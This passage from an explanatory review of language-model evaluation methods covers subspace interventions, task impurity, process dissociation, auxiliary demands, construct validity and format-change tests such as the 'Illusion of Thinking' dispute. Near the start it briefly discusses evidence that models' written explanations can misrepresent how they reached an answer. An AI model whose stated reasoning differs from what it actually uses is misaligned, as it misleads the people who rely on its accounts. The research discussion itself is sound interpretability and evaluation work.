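After the first intervention, Qwen stated the new colour but still chose a person based on the old one. The two subspaces also pointed in largely different directions, with an average cosine of 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Steele and colleagues conclude that different subspaces control the value the model reports and the value it reasons with.

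The timing of the intervention may be a simpler explanation. Qwen has 36 layers, and the researchers' standard intervention was at layer 34. The model may already have selected Anna or Ben by then, so a new colour would arrive too late to affect the result. The second subspace might carry that result rather than a separate copy of the colour. In Falcon3, the standard intervention was at layer 13 of 22, which leaves more layers to run, and changing the colour there also changed the person about half the time. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

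To help decide, researchers could train the second subspace under the old rule, then tell the model that blue things now go to Ben. A swap from a blue object should then produce "Ben" if the subspace carries the colour, or "Anna" if it carries the old conclusion. Steele and colleagues accept that the experiment needs to go beyond a single sorting rule.

The researchers also connect the result with evidence that models' written explanations can misrepresent how the models reached an answer. The double dissociation makes such a mismatch easier to imagine. But the researchers created this mismatch by intervening, so the result does not show how often, without intervention, a model's statements differ from what it uses in its reasoning.

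### Did the search find a component or create one?

An optimised subspace can control an answer without being what the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number from input to output. It has three units:

- The first receives the input but has no connection to the output.
- The second always holds 0, but the output would include twice its value if it became active.
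- The third receives the input and passes it on.

If the input is 1, the units hold 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. Suppose a researcher swaps in activity from an input of 5, along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The units then hold 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output that an input of 5 would produce, although the third unit, which normally determines the output, has not changed.

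Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, on the task in which John gives a drink to Mary. In one layer of neurons, swapping activity along a learned direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the layer's entire activity did not reduce the preference at all. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the swap removed only 13.5 per cent. They do not reject the method altogether, because a direction in the running total to which every layer adds kept nearly all its effect in the same test.

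In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can reject a genuine component. When applied to the third unit in the small network, it leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, so the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. They add that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they count as finding nothing. Wu and colleagues are right about the test, but the comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss. If swapping the whole layer has no useful effect but swapping part of it does, the partial swap has probably created a combination of activity that the model does not normally produce.

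The result also depends on how flexible the search is. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible search can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. Their flexible search got perfect scores even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A search restricted to linear directions came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

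Steele and colleagues used only a few straight directions, so their success is not trivial. Such searches can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carried digit in addition in two versions of a model. The subspaces found used about half the available dimensions, but swapping them produced the intended answer to new problems only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version and 12.5 per cent in the other.

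Comparing a learned subspace with a random one of the same size is a useful but limited check. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a few random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space capture very little of a model's activity, while a learned subspace may capture much more. The learned subspace could therefore have a larger effect just because it captures more activity, whatever that activity is for.

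Steele and colleagues also found that a subspace trained on hypothetical situations controlled answers about beliefs and about the past, although the search had not used those prompts. This is better evidence that they found something the model uses than the double dissociation is, because two searches with different goals might find two ways of disturbing the same process. Another useful test would be to delete each subspace, much as Du and colleagues deleted information about Drew, and see which answers the model can no longer give. This would test whether the model ordinarily needs the subspace, provided that no backup takes over, because swapping shows only that the subspace can control an answer.

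## Why no test measures one ability alone

One question can measure several abilities. For example, Merullo and colleagues' word problems measured arithmetic as well as reasoning. Yet researchers who study recall and reasoning have to assume that some questions measure recall and others measure reasoning.

### Task impurity

Any test also draws on abilities other than the one researchers want to measure, a problem psychologists call task impurity. The term comes from research on executive functions, the general-purpose processes that control the rest of thinking, such as switching between tasks or holding back a habitual response. An executive function works by controlling other processes, so a test of it must also involve those processes. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) takes this point from work by Paul Burgess and others in 1997.

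In one test, people judge whether a shape is in the same place as it was two steps earlier. A low score alone does not show why someone did badly. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* explains that the cause could be a general executive problem, a specific problem with updating memory, or a problem with spatial processing unrelated to executive functions.

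Task impurity may also explain some double dissociations. Some patients fail the card-sorting test that Milner and colleagues gave H.M. and K.M. but pass the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs from one peg to another, and other patients show the reverse. Researchers have taken this as evidence that there is more than one executive function. But Miyake and colleagues cite evidence that poor short-term memory for speech, which K.F. had, can also make people lose track of the current sorting rule and keep using an old one.

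### A double dissociation made of answer formats

Suppose two language models are equally good at arithmetic and history, and would get 90 per cent right in both subjects if the answer format caused no trouble. A researcher tests arithmetic by asking for answers in a template, and history with multiple-choice questions. Model A manages the template 95 per cent of the time but correctly indicates its chosen option only 50 per cent of the time. Model B has the opposite strengths. Ignoring lucky guesses, we can calculate their scores like this:

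score = target ability × skill at the answer format

| Model | Arithmetic, in a template | History, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| B | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 |

This looks like a double dissociation between arithmetic and history, although the models do not differ in either ability. The modest conclusion from a double dissociation, that each test depends on something the other does not need, is still true. But the researcher wrongly identifies those things as arithmetic and history.

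Multiplying the two numbers assumes independence, meaning that a model is as likely to get the format wrong on a question it can answer as on one it can't. If as many of its format errors as possible fell on questions it would have got wrong anyway, the lower score would be 0.50. If they all fell on questions it could answer, the lower score would be 0.40. The higher score would be between 0.85 and 0.90. The false double dissociation therefore appears with or without independence, but some methods of correcting for it depend on that assumption.

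### Measuring the extra demand separately

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the target ability, such as following an answer template. The obvious remedy is a control task that measures only the auxiliary demand. For example, the researcher could give each model the answer and ask it only to put it in the template. Model B would score 0.5 on this control task. Dividing its arithmetic score of 0.45 by 0.5 gives 0.9, the correct value.

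Psychologists more often subtract the score in one condition from the score in another. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information*, describe a test in which people say which way an arrow points. In the harder condition, the arrows around it point the other way, and in the easier one, it is surrounded by dashes. The extra time people take in the harder condition is supposed to measure how well they can ignore distractions, because the task is otherwise the same.

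Subtraction assumes that demands add up without affecting one another. In the example with two models, they multiply instead. Model A scores 0.5 on the multiple-choice format alone and 0.45 on history, a loss of 0.05. Model B scores 0.95 and 0.855, a loss of 0.095. A researcher who subtracted would conclude that history was nearly twice as hard for B, although both models know it equally well. People may also change their strategy between conditions, and *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control* gives the example of changing how confident they want to be in their response.

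Differences between scores also tend to be unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of random error. If two conditions have equally spread scores, then:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation)

Subtracting the score in one condition from the score in another removes much of what the conditions share but leaves the errors in both. If two conditions each had a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them would have a reliability of only 0.5. Löffler and colleagues cite a review of 406 measures of executive functions in which difference scores meant to capture inhibition had an average reliability of 0.63.

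Unreliability is easier to fix in language models because researchers can ask them thousands of questions. Interactions between demands are a more serious problem. A model may fill in a template perfectly when it is given the answer but make mistakes in it when it also has to solve a problem. The control task would then underestimate the effect of the format.

### Setting two processes against each other

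In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed the process dissociation procedure, which does not require a test that measures only one process. It compares a condition in which two processes lead to the same response with one in which they conflict. Yonelinas (2001) explains that Jacoby used it to separate recollection from familiarity. Recollection includes remembering where or when a person encountered a word. Familiarity can distinguish old words from new ones, but not two equally familiar words from different lists.

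Suppose people study a list that includes "motel" and later have to complete "mot–". In the inclusion condition, they try to use a word from the list and otherwise write whatever comes to mind. In the exclusion condition, they must avoid words from the list. Let R be the probability that they recollect "motel", and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically:

inclusion = R + A × (1 − R)

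exclusion = A × (1 − R)

In the exclusion condition, people write "motel" only if it comes to mind and they do not recollect that it was on the list. Rearranging the equations gives:

R = inclusion − exclusion

A = exclusion ÷ (1 − R)

If people write "motel" 70 per cent of the time in the inclusion condition and 30 per cent of the time in the exclusion condition, then R is 0.4 and A is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

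Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, used the procedure to separate conscious from unconscious perception, and argued that standard measures substantially overestimate the conscious part. McCabe, Roediger and Karpicke (2011) used it to study free recall, in which people list whatever words they can remember. They found that automatic processes contribute to free recall as well as recollection, even though the task might seem a fairly pure test of recollection.

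The equations assume that recollection and automatic memory are independent. Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman objected in 1995 that some words may be easy for both. Suppose half the words have an R and an A of 0.8, and the other half have an R of 0 and an A of 0.2. The true average of A is 0.5. But the average inclusion score is 0.58 and the average exclusion score is 0.18, so the equations give an estimate for A of only 0.3. If distraction during study then eliminates recollection and leaves automatic memory unchanged, both scores become 0.5 and the estimate of A rises to 0.5, so distraction wrongly appears to have strengthened automatic memory.

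Jacoby, Toth and Begg (1997) replied to this criticism in *In defense of functional independence*. Jacoby (1998), in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory*, later showed that the estimates depend on people's strategies. When people used the fragment to retrieve a studied word directly, distraction reduced recollection and hardly affected automatic memory. When they instead thought of possible words and then checked whether they recognised them, the estimates were paradoxical. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports another violation, in which the estimate of familiarity depended on whether people took the test with full or divided attention, which should not affect an automatic process. The procedure can be useful, but researchers need evidence that people are doing the task the way the equations assume.

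Researchers could adapt it to separate recall from reasoning in a language model. Both would lead to the well-known answer on a famous puzzle, but only recall would do so on a version altered to make that answer wrong. If a model gave the well-known answer to 80 per cent of the famous puzzles and 20 per cent of the altered ones, the equations would give 0.6 for reasoning and 0.5 for recall. The assumption that recall and reasoning are independent would again be questionable, because Du and colleagues found that a model's memorised wrong sums depended partly on the parts it used to work out right ones.

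### Finding what several tests share

A third remedy is to give several tests of the same ability that differ in everything else, and estimate what they have in common, which statisticians call a latent variable, or factor. Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students nine tasks, three for each of three executive functions: shifting between tasks, updating the contents of memory, and inhibiting a habitual response. For shifting, the students alternated between adding and subtracting, between judging numbers and letters, and between identifying a large figure and the small figures that formed it. These tasks have little in common apart from the need to shift.

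Scores on the nine tasks correlated only weakly, at 0.34 or less, but the three factors correlated between 0.42 and 0.63. Impure tests can produce this difference. If two tasks each correlate 0.5 with their own factor, and the factors correlate 0.6, the tasks should correlate only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. Someone who looked only at the tasks might wrongly conclude that the abilities were almost unrelated. Miyake and colleagues could reject both the hypothesis that the three functions were the same and the hypothesis that they were independent.

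Among the students, card sorting was most closely related to shifting, and the Tower of Hanoi to inhibition. The patients who had opposite problems with these two tests may therefore have had different executive problems. But the coefficient linking shifting to card-sorting errors was only 0.38, so shifting explained about 14 per cent of the variation in those errors. Someone could do badly at card sorting for many other reasons.

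A latent variable filters out impurities that differ from test to test but keeps whatever all the tests share, including things nobody meant to measure. Löffler and colleagues tested 148 people on nine executive tasks and three very simple ones, such as saying which side of the screen a plus sign was on. They concluded that the factor common to the executive tasks was just the general speed at which people take in information. Similarly, if every test of a language model were multiple-choice, skill at multiple choice would look like part of the model's general ability. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing each ability in several formats.

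The results can also depend on the sample and the choice of statistical model. *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, a 2018 review by Karr and colleagues, covered 46 samples with 9,756 people in total. The studies supported different numbers of factors, from one upwards, and the preferred number varied with age.

### Auxiliary demands in small models

Developmental psychologists have long worried that children fail some tests because of auxiliary demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands similarly cause more trouble for less capable models. They used 13 models from five families, with between 1 and 70 billion weights and no training beyond next-token prediction. For each of four abilities, they compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one:

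| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

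Hu and Frank called the difference between the two tests the demand gap. It was significantly larger in smaller models for every ability except resisting tempting answers. One question for that ability asked for the price of a coat when a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, and the right one is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, so they did not do better overall. Hu and Frank also tested one model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training. In both cases, the ability appeared earlier in training on the less demanding test.

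Guessing could explain part of the result for digit patterns. A small model that can only guess would sometimes pick the right option but almost never write the right digits, so it would show a demand gap without having any hidden ability. Guessing can't explain the result for word prediction, where Hu and Frank measured the probability of the right word under both methods, so that result is better evidence that demands hide more ability in small models than in large ones. In the Pythia family, however, the gap on three of the four abilities hardly changed with size.

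Those models are very weak by current standards, but later work suggests that auxiliary demands still matter. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three tests for ten models, most of them released in 2025. In one test, a model searches numbered boxes for hidden tokens. Naming a box that did not exist counted as a grounding failure, and reopening a box the model had just found empty counted as a cognitive failure. When the boxes appeared in pictures, weaker models had relatively more grounding failures, while the best models' failures were mostly cognitive. This is roughly what Hu and Frank would predict.

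The same demands did not lower every stronger model's score. On 200 pattern puzzles presented as text, GPT-5's score rose from 54 to 60.5 per cent when it had to write the answer instead of choosing it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56 to 38.5 per cent. Their multiple-choice scores differed by only four questions, so their change in rank might be luck. But Claude's drop is too large to dismiss as luck, and guessing among eight options explains only part of it. Haznitrama and colleagues had switched off Claude's reasoning for this test, so the comparison shows how the models performed under these settings, not which is better at recognising patterns.

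### Performance and competence

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use such results to defend the old distinction in linguistics between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions, which is close to what this field calls a capability. They complain that researchers readily accept that a good score may not reflect competence, but are slower to accept that a bad score may not reflect a lack of it.

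An early study found that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The original comparison had therefore partly measured how well each group had been prepared for the task.

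They describe two other reasons why a competent model might fail. First, it may have too little computation to reach the answer. One experimental model, which can repeat its internal processing before it responds, was asked to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big." It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and correctly favoured "glow sticks" after more. Second, another process may interfere, as memorised answers did in Du and colleagues' addition model.

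One objection to this distinction is that it can excuse any failure. Someone determined to credit a model with an ability can blame each bad score on the format, the prompt or a lack of time. A dispute about letter analogies illustrates the danger. In one such problem, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse on these problems when the alphabet was reordered, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the reordered version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly.

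Millière and Rathkopf's criteria help somewhat. They count something as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the target ability. But people disagree about the second criterion. Counting positions is an auxiliary demand if analogy means only seeing that two changes are alike, but not if it includes carrying out the change in an unfamiliar alphabet, and more data cannot settle which meaning researchers should use.

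A control task can often settle whether a particular excuse for a model's failure is true. If counting is the only obstacle to solving letter analogies, models should solve them once they are given the position of each letter. If they still fail, their defenders need a different explanation. A control task can also limit how much an excuse explains. Suppose a model scores 0.1 on a test and 0.5 on its format alone. If handling the format is independent of the target ability, that ability is only 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Even if every format error fell on a question the model could otherwise answer, the ability would be at most 0.6. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct method is to look inside the model for the cause of the failure.

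### One factor across 156 models

Researchers have also used correlations between test scores across models to ask how many abilities there are. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard tests and found that models doing well on one test usually did well on the rest. They identified a single general factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation and correlated above 0.76 with every test.

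The factor describes how models differ from one another, so it does not show that each model has a single component behind all its abilities. Models may differ in ways that improve many separate components at once. Expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, though these are separate parts. Similarly, developers who train a larger model on more text tend to improve its grammar, arithmetic and knowledge together.

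A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each model has separate components for language and arithmetic, and the quality of each component depends partly on the overall scale of training and partly on other things that affect only that component. If scale contributes a variance of 3 and the other things contribute 1, then:

correlation = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

Arithmetic and language would correlate strongly across models even if they shared no parts, and damaging the arithmetic component in one model would still leave its language intact. The general factor is therefore compatible both with Han and colleagues' finding that different domains depend on largely different neurons and with models that do everything with the same neurons.

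The models are also not independent subjects. A random sample of 156 people would contain few close relatives, but developers release models in families, with similar designs and training data, and may train one model on another's output. Statisticians can estimate how much information such a sample contains:

effective number = number of models ÷ (1 + (family size − 1) × similarity)

The similarity is the correlation between members of the same family. If the 156 models came in 13 families of 12, with a similarity of 0.8, they would provide about as much information as 16 independent models (156 ÷ 9.8). The family sizes and similarity are invented, but they show that the 75 per cent figure could be much less certain than a sample of 156 suggests.

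Differences between model families can also create a correlation. If one developer's models are good at both language and arithmetic and another's are bad at both, the two abilities will correlate across all the models, even if they are unrelated within each family. Hu and Frank partly allowed for this by letting the effects of size and test method vary between families. But they had only five families, so their analysis rests on few independent cases.

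### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of it:

- On Denny Borsboom's account, the ability must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in scores.
- On the account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the evidence must support the way people interpret and use the scores.
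- On the account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the scores must fit a nomological network, a theory of how the ability relates to other abilities and to particular tasks.

Freiesleben prefers nomological networks for language models. Borsboom's account requires evidence about causes inside the model, and so far researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane's account gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. With a nomological network, researchers first state which narrower tasks an ability should include and how it should relate to other abilities. For example, reasoning should include continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and scores on it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They then design tests of the narrower tasks and check whether the expected relations hold.

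If tests do not correlate as a theory predicts, either the tests or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the tests first, because methods for designing tests of language models are still immature. This advice is sensible, but the general factor makes it harder to apply. If every test correlates at least 0.76 with one factor, any two tests should correlate at about 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58 or more. A good test of reasoning might then correlate with a test of emotional intelligence simply because larger models do better on both.

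Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing models with similar general ability. They could also look for the expected relations within a single model, using Han and colleagues' method of disabling the neurons for one task and testing the model on another. If disabling the neurons for continuing sequences harmed syllogisms but not grammar or emotional questions, that would support the theory, and the model's size could not explain the result. A shared answer format still could, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the same questions in a different form.

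## What changing the format of a problem reveals

A person can fail one task and pass another that depends on the same information. The best-known example is D.F., a woman who could no longer recognise shapes by sight after carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues tested her with a card and a slot set at different angles, and reported the results in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (1991). She was often badly wrong when she had to turn the card to match the slot's angle, but she could post the card through the slot almost as well as people without brain damage.

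D.F. used her hand and a card in both tasks, so trouble with speaking or moving could not explain why she failed to match the angle. She also began turning the card correctly before it touched the slot, so visual information about the angle must have reached her hand.

Matching seems to require a judgement of the angle, and D.F. really did have trouble making one. Her success at posting the card therefore does not show that she could see the angle after all and that the matching task was unfair. Goodale and Milner argued that perceiving and acting use separate visual components, but her case did not establish this by itself. It was a single dissociation, and posting a card might need less precise information than matching. People with optic ataxia show the reverse pattern, as they can often recognise objects that they cannot reach for accurately. Researchers still disagree about how far D.F.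 relied on sight alone to guide her hand. In 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that her grip no longer matched the sizes of objects when she could not feel them at the end of each reach, but Goodale and others rejected his explanation.

### What a reformatting test can show

In a reformatting test, researchers pose the same problem in another format to find out whether the format caused a failure. With a language model, they might replace a picture with text, a written answer with multiple choice, or a list of steps with a program.

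If the model succeeds in the new format, it has some route to the answer. That route may not use the ability that the first format tested, just as posting a card may not require a judgement of its angle. There are also less interesting explanations for the success:

- The new format may supply part of the solution. Someone who cannot draw a map of Europe may still be able to label one.
- It may permit a shortcut. If the longest option is usually right, a model can do well on a multiple-choice test without understanding the questions. Researchers can check for this by showing the model the options alone.
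- It may make guessing easier. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent right when it writes answers and 40 per cent when it chooses between four options. Corrected for chance, the second score is only 20 per cent, so most of the apparent gain disappears.

Failure in both formats is also hard to interpret. The new format may bring difficulties of its own, so the model could be failing for a different reason in each.

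### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Developers usually present such puzzles to language models as text, with a digit for each colour.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 of these puzzles, presented both as text and as images. The models had to produce the final grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended. The table shows results for models that could write and run Python code. For text, the paper reports intended-rule figures separately for right and wrong grids, and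 the table combines them.

| Model | Right grid, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, text | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | 57% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | 46% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | 57% | 14% |

Using images instead of text lowers all three models' scores on the grids by roughly the same amount, but lowers their scores on the rules by different amounts. For o3, the gap between text and images is 46 points on the grids and only 17 on the rules, so much of its trouble with images lay in producing the exact grid rather than in finding the rule. Claude's gap is almost as large on the rules (43 points) as on the grids (48 points). Either Claude could not see the pictures well enough to find the rule, or it reasoned less well about pictures, and we cannot tell which from these scores.

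o3 did much better with Python than without it, when it got only 5.6 per cent of the image grids right. Beger and colleagues found that models often had trouble recognising the size of a grid and used computer-vision software to partly make up for this. The improvement suggests that reading the pictures was a major obstacle for o3. It does not mean that o3 could read them unaided, because the software supplied part of the solution.

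The text format had a different problem, because digits allow shortcuts that colours do not. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. In another, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the rarest numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. About 27 per cent of o3's correct text grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. However, the people saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts with digits.

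A model's stated rule is imperfect evidence of how it solved a puzzle. The grids followed the stated rules in over 90 per cent of the cases checked, but when the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases. The percentages in the table are therefore more reliable than any single example. A rule in words can also be vaguer than a grid, so a model might state the right idea without having worked out the details.

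More recent studies have not repeated this comparison with the best current models. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind for *ConceptARC at Scale*, which models could not have seen in training, but presented them only as text. The best open-weight model they tested got 63.5 per cent of the test grids right, but it solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. This suggests that many of its correct grids did not come from a rule it could apply reliably.

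Studies of other tasks have found that models still do worse with images than with text, though how much worse depends on the model. In *TwinICL* (2026), six models learned tasks from 16 examples and scored between 12 and 29 points lower with images. The gap was smaller for tasks about relations, partly because the models scored close to chance on some of them in both formats. A small gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles images well. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared ordinary text with pictures of the same text and found that the pictures lowered scores by 31 points in one model and 0.3 in another, with the other models in between.

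*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models were much less likely to reason step by step when text reached them as an image, and attributes much of the gap between their text and image scores to this. If so, a model may score low on images because it didn't start reasoning, even if it can see and reason well. The gap was much smaller for photographs and scans of real documents, so artificial images may exaggerate the problem.

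Formats can complement one another. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, built a system that attempts harder puzzles of this type using text, images and code, then uses a model to choose between the attempts. It solved 72.9 per cent of them, compared with 54.2 per cent for the best single model at the time. It also made up to 29 attempts per puzzle, so the variety of formats may not explain all of the improvement.

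### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fail completely once a problem becomes complex enough. They tested such models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which only one disc may move at a time and no disc may rest on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less working, although they had plenty of room to write more.

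*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a quick reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that the tested models had to list every move. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated about ten tokens per move. With 15 discs, the list would need about 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000 or 100,000. Lawsen therefore asked for a short program that would print the moves instead. Several models did this for 15 discs with very high accuracy, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics.

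The program shows that the models could give a method for solving the puzzle. It is weaker evidence that they could have carried out the moves themselves, because the computer running the program does that. The puzzle is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model may recall the program rather than work it out.

Output limits cannot explain the earliest failures. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and a full solution for eight discs takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first mistake in these solutions typically came at around move 40. Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before they reached their limits, and suggested that the models cut their answers short. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

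Another possibility is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.8 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 60% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0% |

This would produce a steep decline without any change in how well the model reasons. But Shojaee and colleagues found an even steeper decline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, which fits the first row, yet most of the models collapsed before nine discs. Based on these figures, the models seem to make more mistakes per move on larger puzzles, not just more mistakes in total.

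Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and started each new request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight discs. This is evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation. But the new format also adds a difficulty, because each request starts partway through the puzzle and the model has to work out what the plan was.

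Critics were clearly right that another puzzle, River Crossing, included versions that can't be solved. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three people, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but the original study counted these versions as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the impossible versions, and pointed out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

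Not all reasoning models failed that early. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and reliably solved versions with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, because they allow very few solutions. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a model that succeeds with 100 pairs may fail on some smaller versions.

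Later studies have changed the conditions but have not settled the dispute. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used eight discs or fewer so that output limits could not explain failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed a task of over a million moves. Its system gave each move to a separate agent, chose answers by vote and discarded responses that showed signs of unreliability. This shows what a carefully designed system can do, but the system managed the sequence of moves, which a single model would have had to do itself.

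In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) also found sharp declines on nine puzzles, with models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They predicted that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grew, while reliance on familiar patterns would fail abruptly. They also note that if each step is right with probability p, the chance of completing L steps is about p to the power L, which falls sharply for long solutions. This makes the test doubtful, because a careful reasoner who occasionally slips would also fail abruptly.

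The two sides' results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Lawsen found that models could write down the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting a procedure in the prompt did not help models carry it out. We would expect both results if the models knew what to do but could not do it reliably for long. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether "reasoning" includes carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

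### A loss that depended on the answer format

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek. They work for the company that released the resulting models, but they report many of their own mistakes, including one about common sense. All 12 trained versions they compared scored lower than the original on everyday reasoning questions, with a deficit of 3.0 percentage points. This looked like forgetting, a common side effect of further training. But when they asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only a letter as the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

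They concluded that the models had never lost the capability. The reversal makes forgetting a less likely explanation, but it is not decisive because the differences are small. On 300 questions, 3.0 points is nine questions and 1.7 points is five. Retraining one version with only the random seed changed moved its average score across several subjects by 7.7 points. A consistent deficit in 12 versions doesn't rule out luck, because they share the original model as a baseline, and a few lucky answers by the original would make all of them look worse.

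The new format also changed the task, because a model that answers with a letter does not write out its reasoning. The second test therefore measured how well the models could choose an answer without doing so. The trained models might have kept that ability but become slightly worse at reasoning through a question at length, which would matter to anyone who uses them that way. On a larger test, one released model scored 75.8 per cent on common sense, compared with 82.4 for the original model. It was still four points behind when only answers in the requested format were counted.

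The same format was useless for testing logic. When the original model could answer only with a letter, it scored 29.6 per cent, slightly below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. It evidently needed to write out intermediate steps. If the original model already fails in a format, a low score from a trained version cannot show whether training damaged the ability. Researchers therefore need to check that a format works for each ability they use it to test.

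### How much of the difference comes from scoring?

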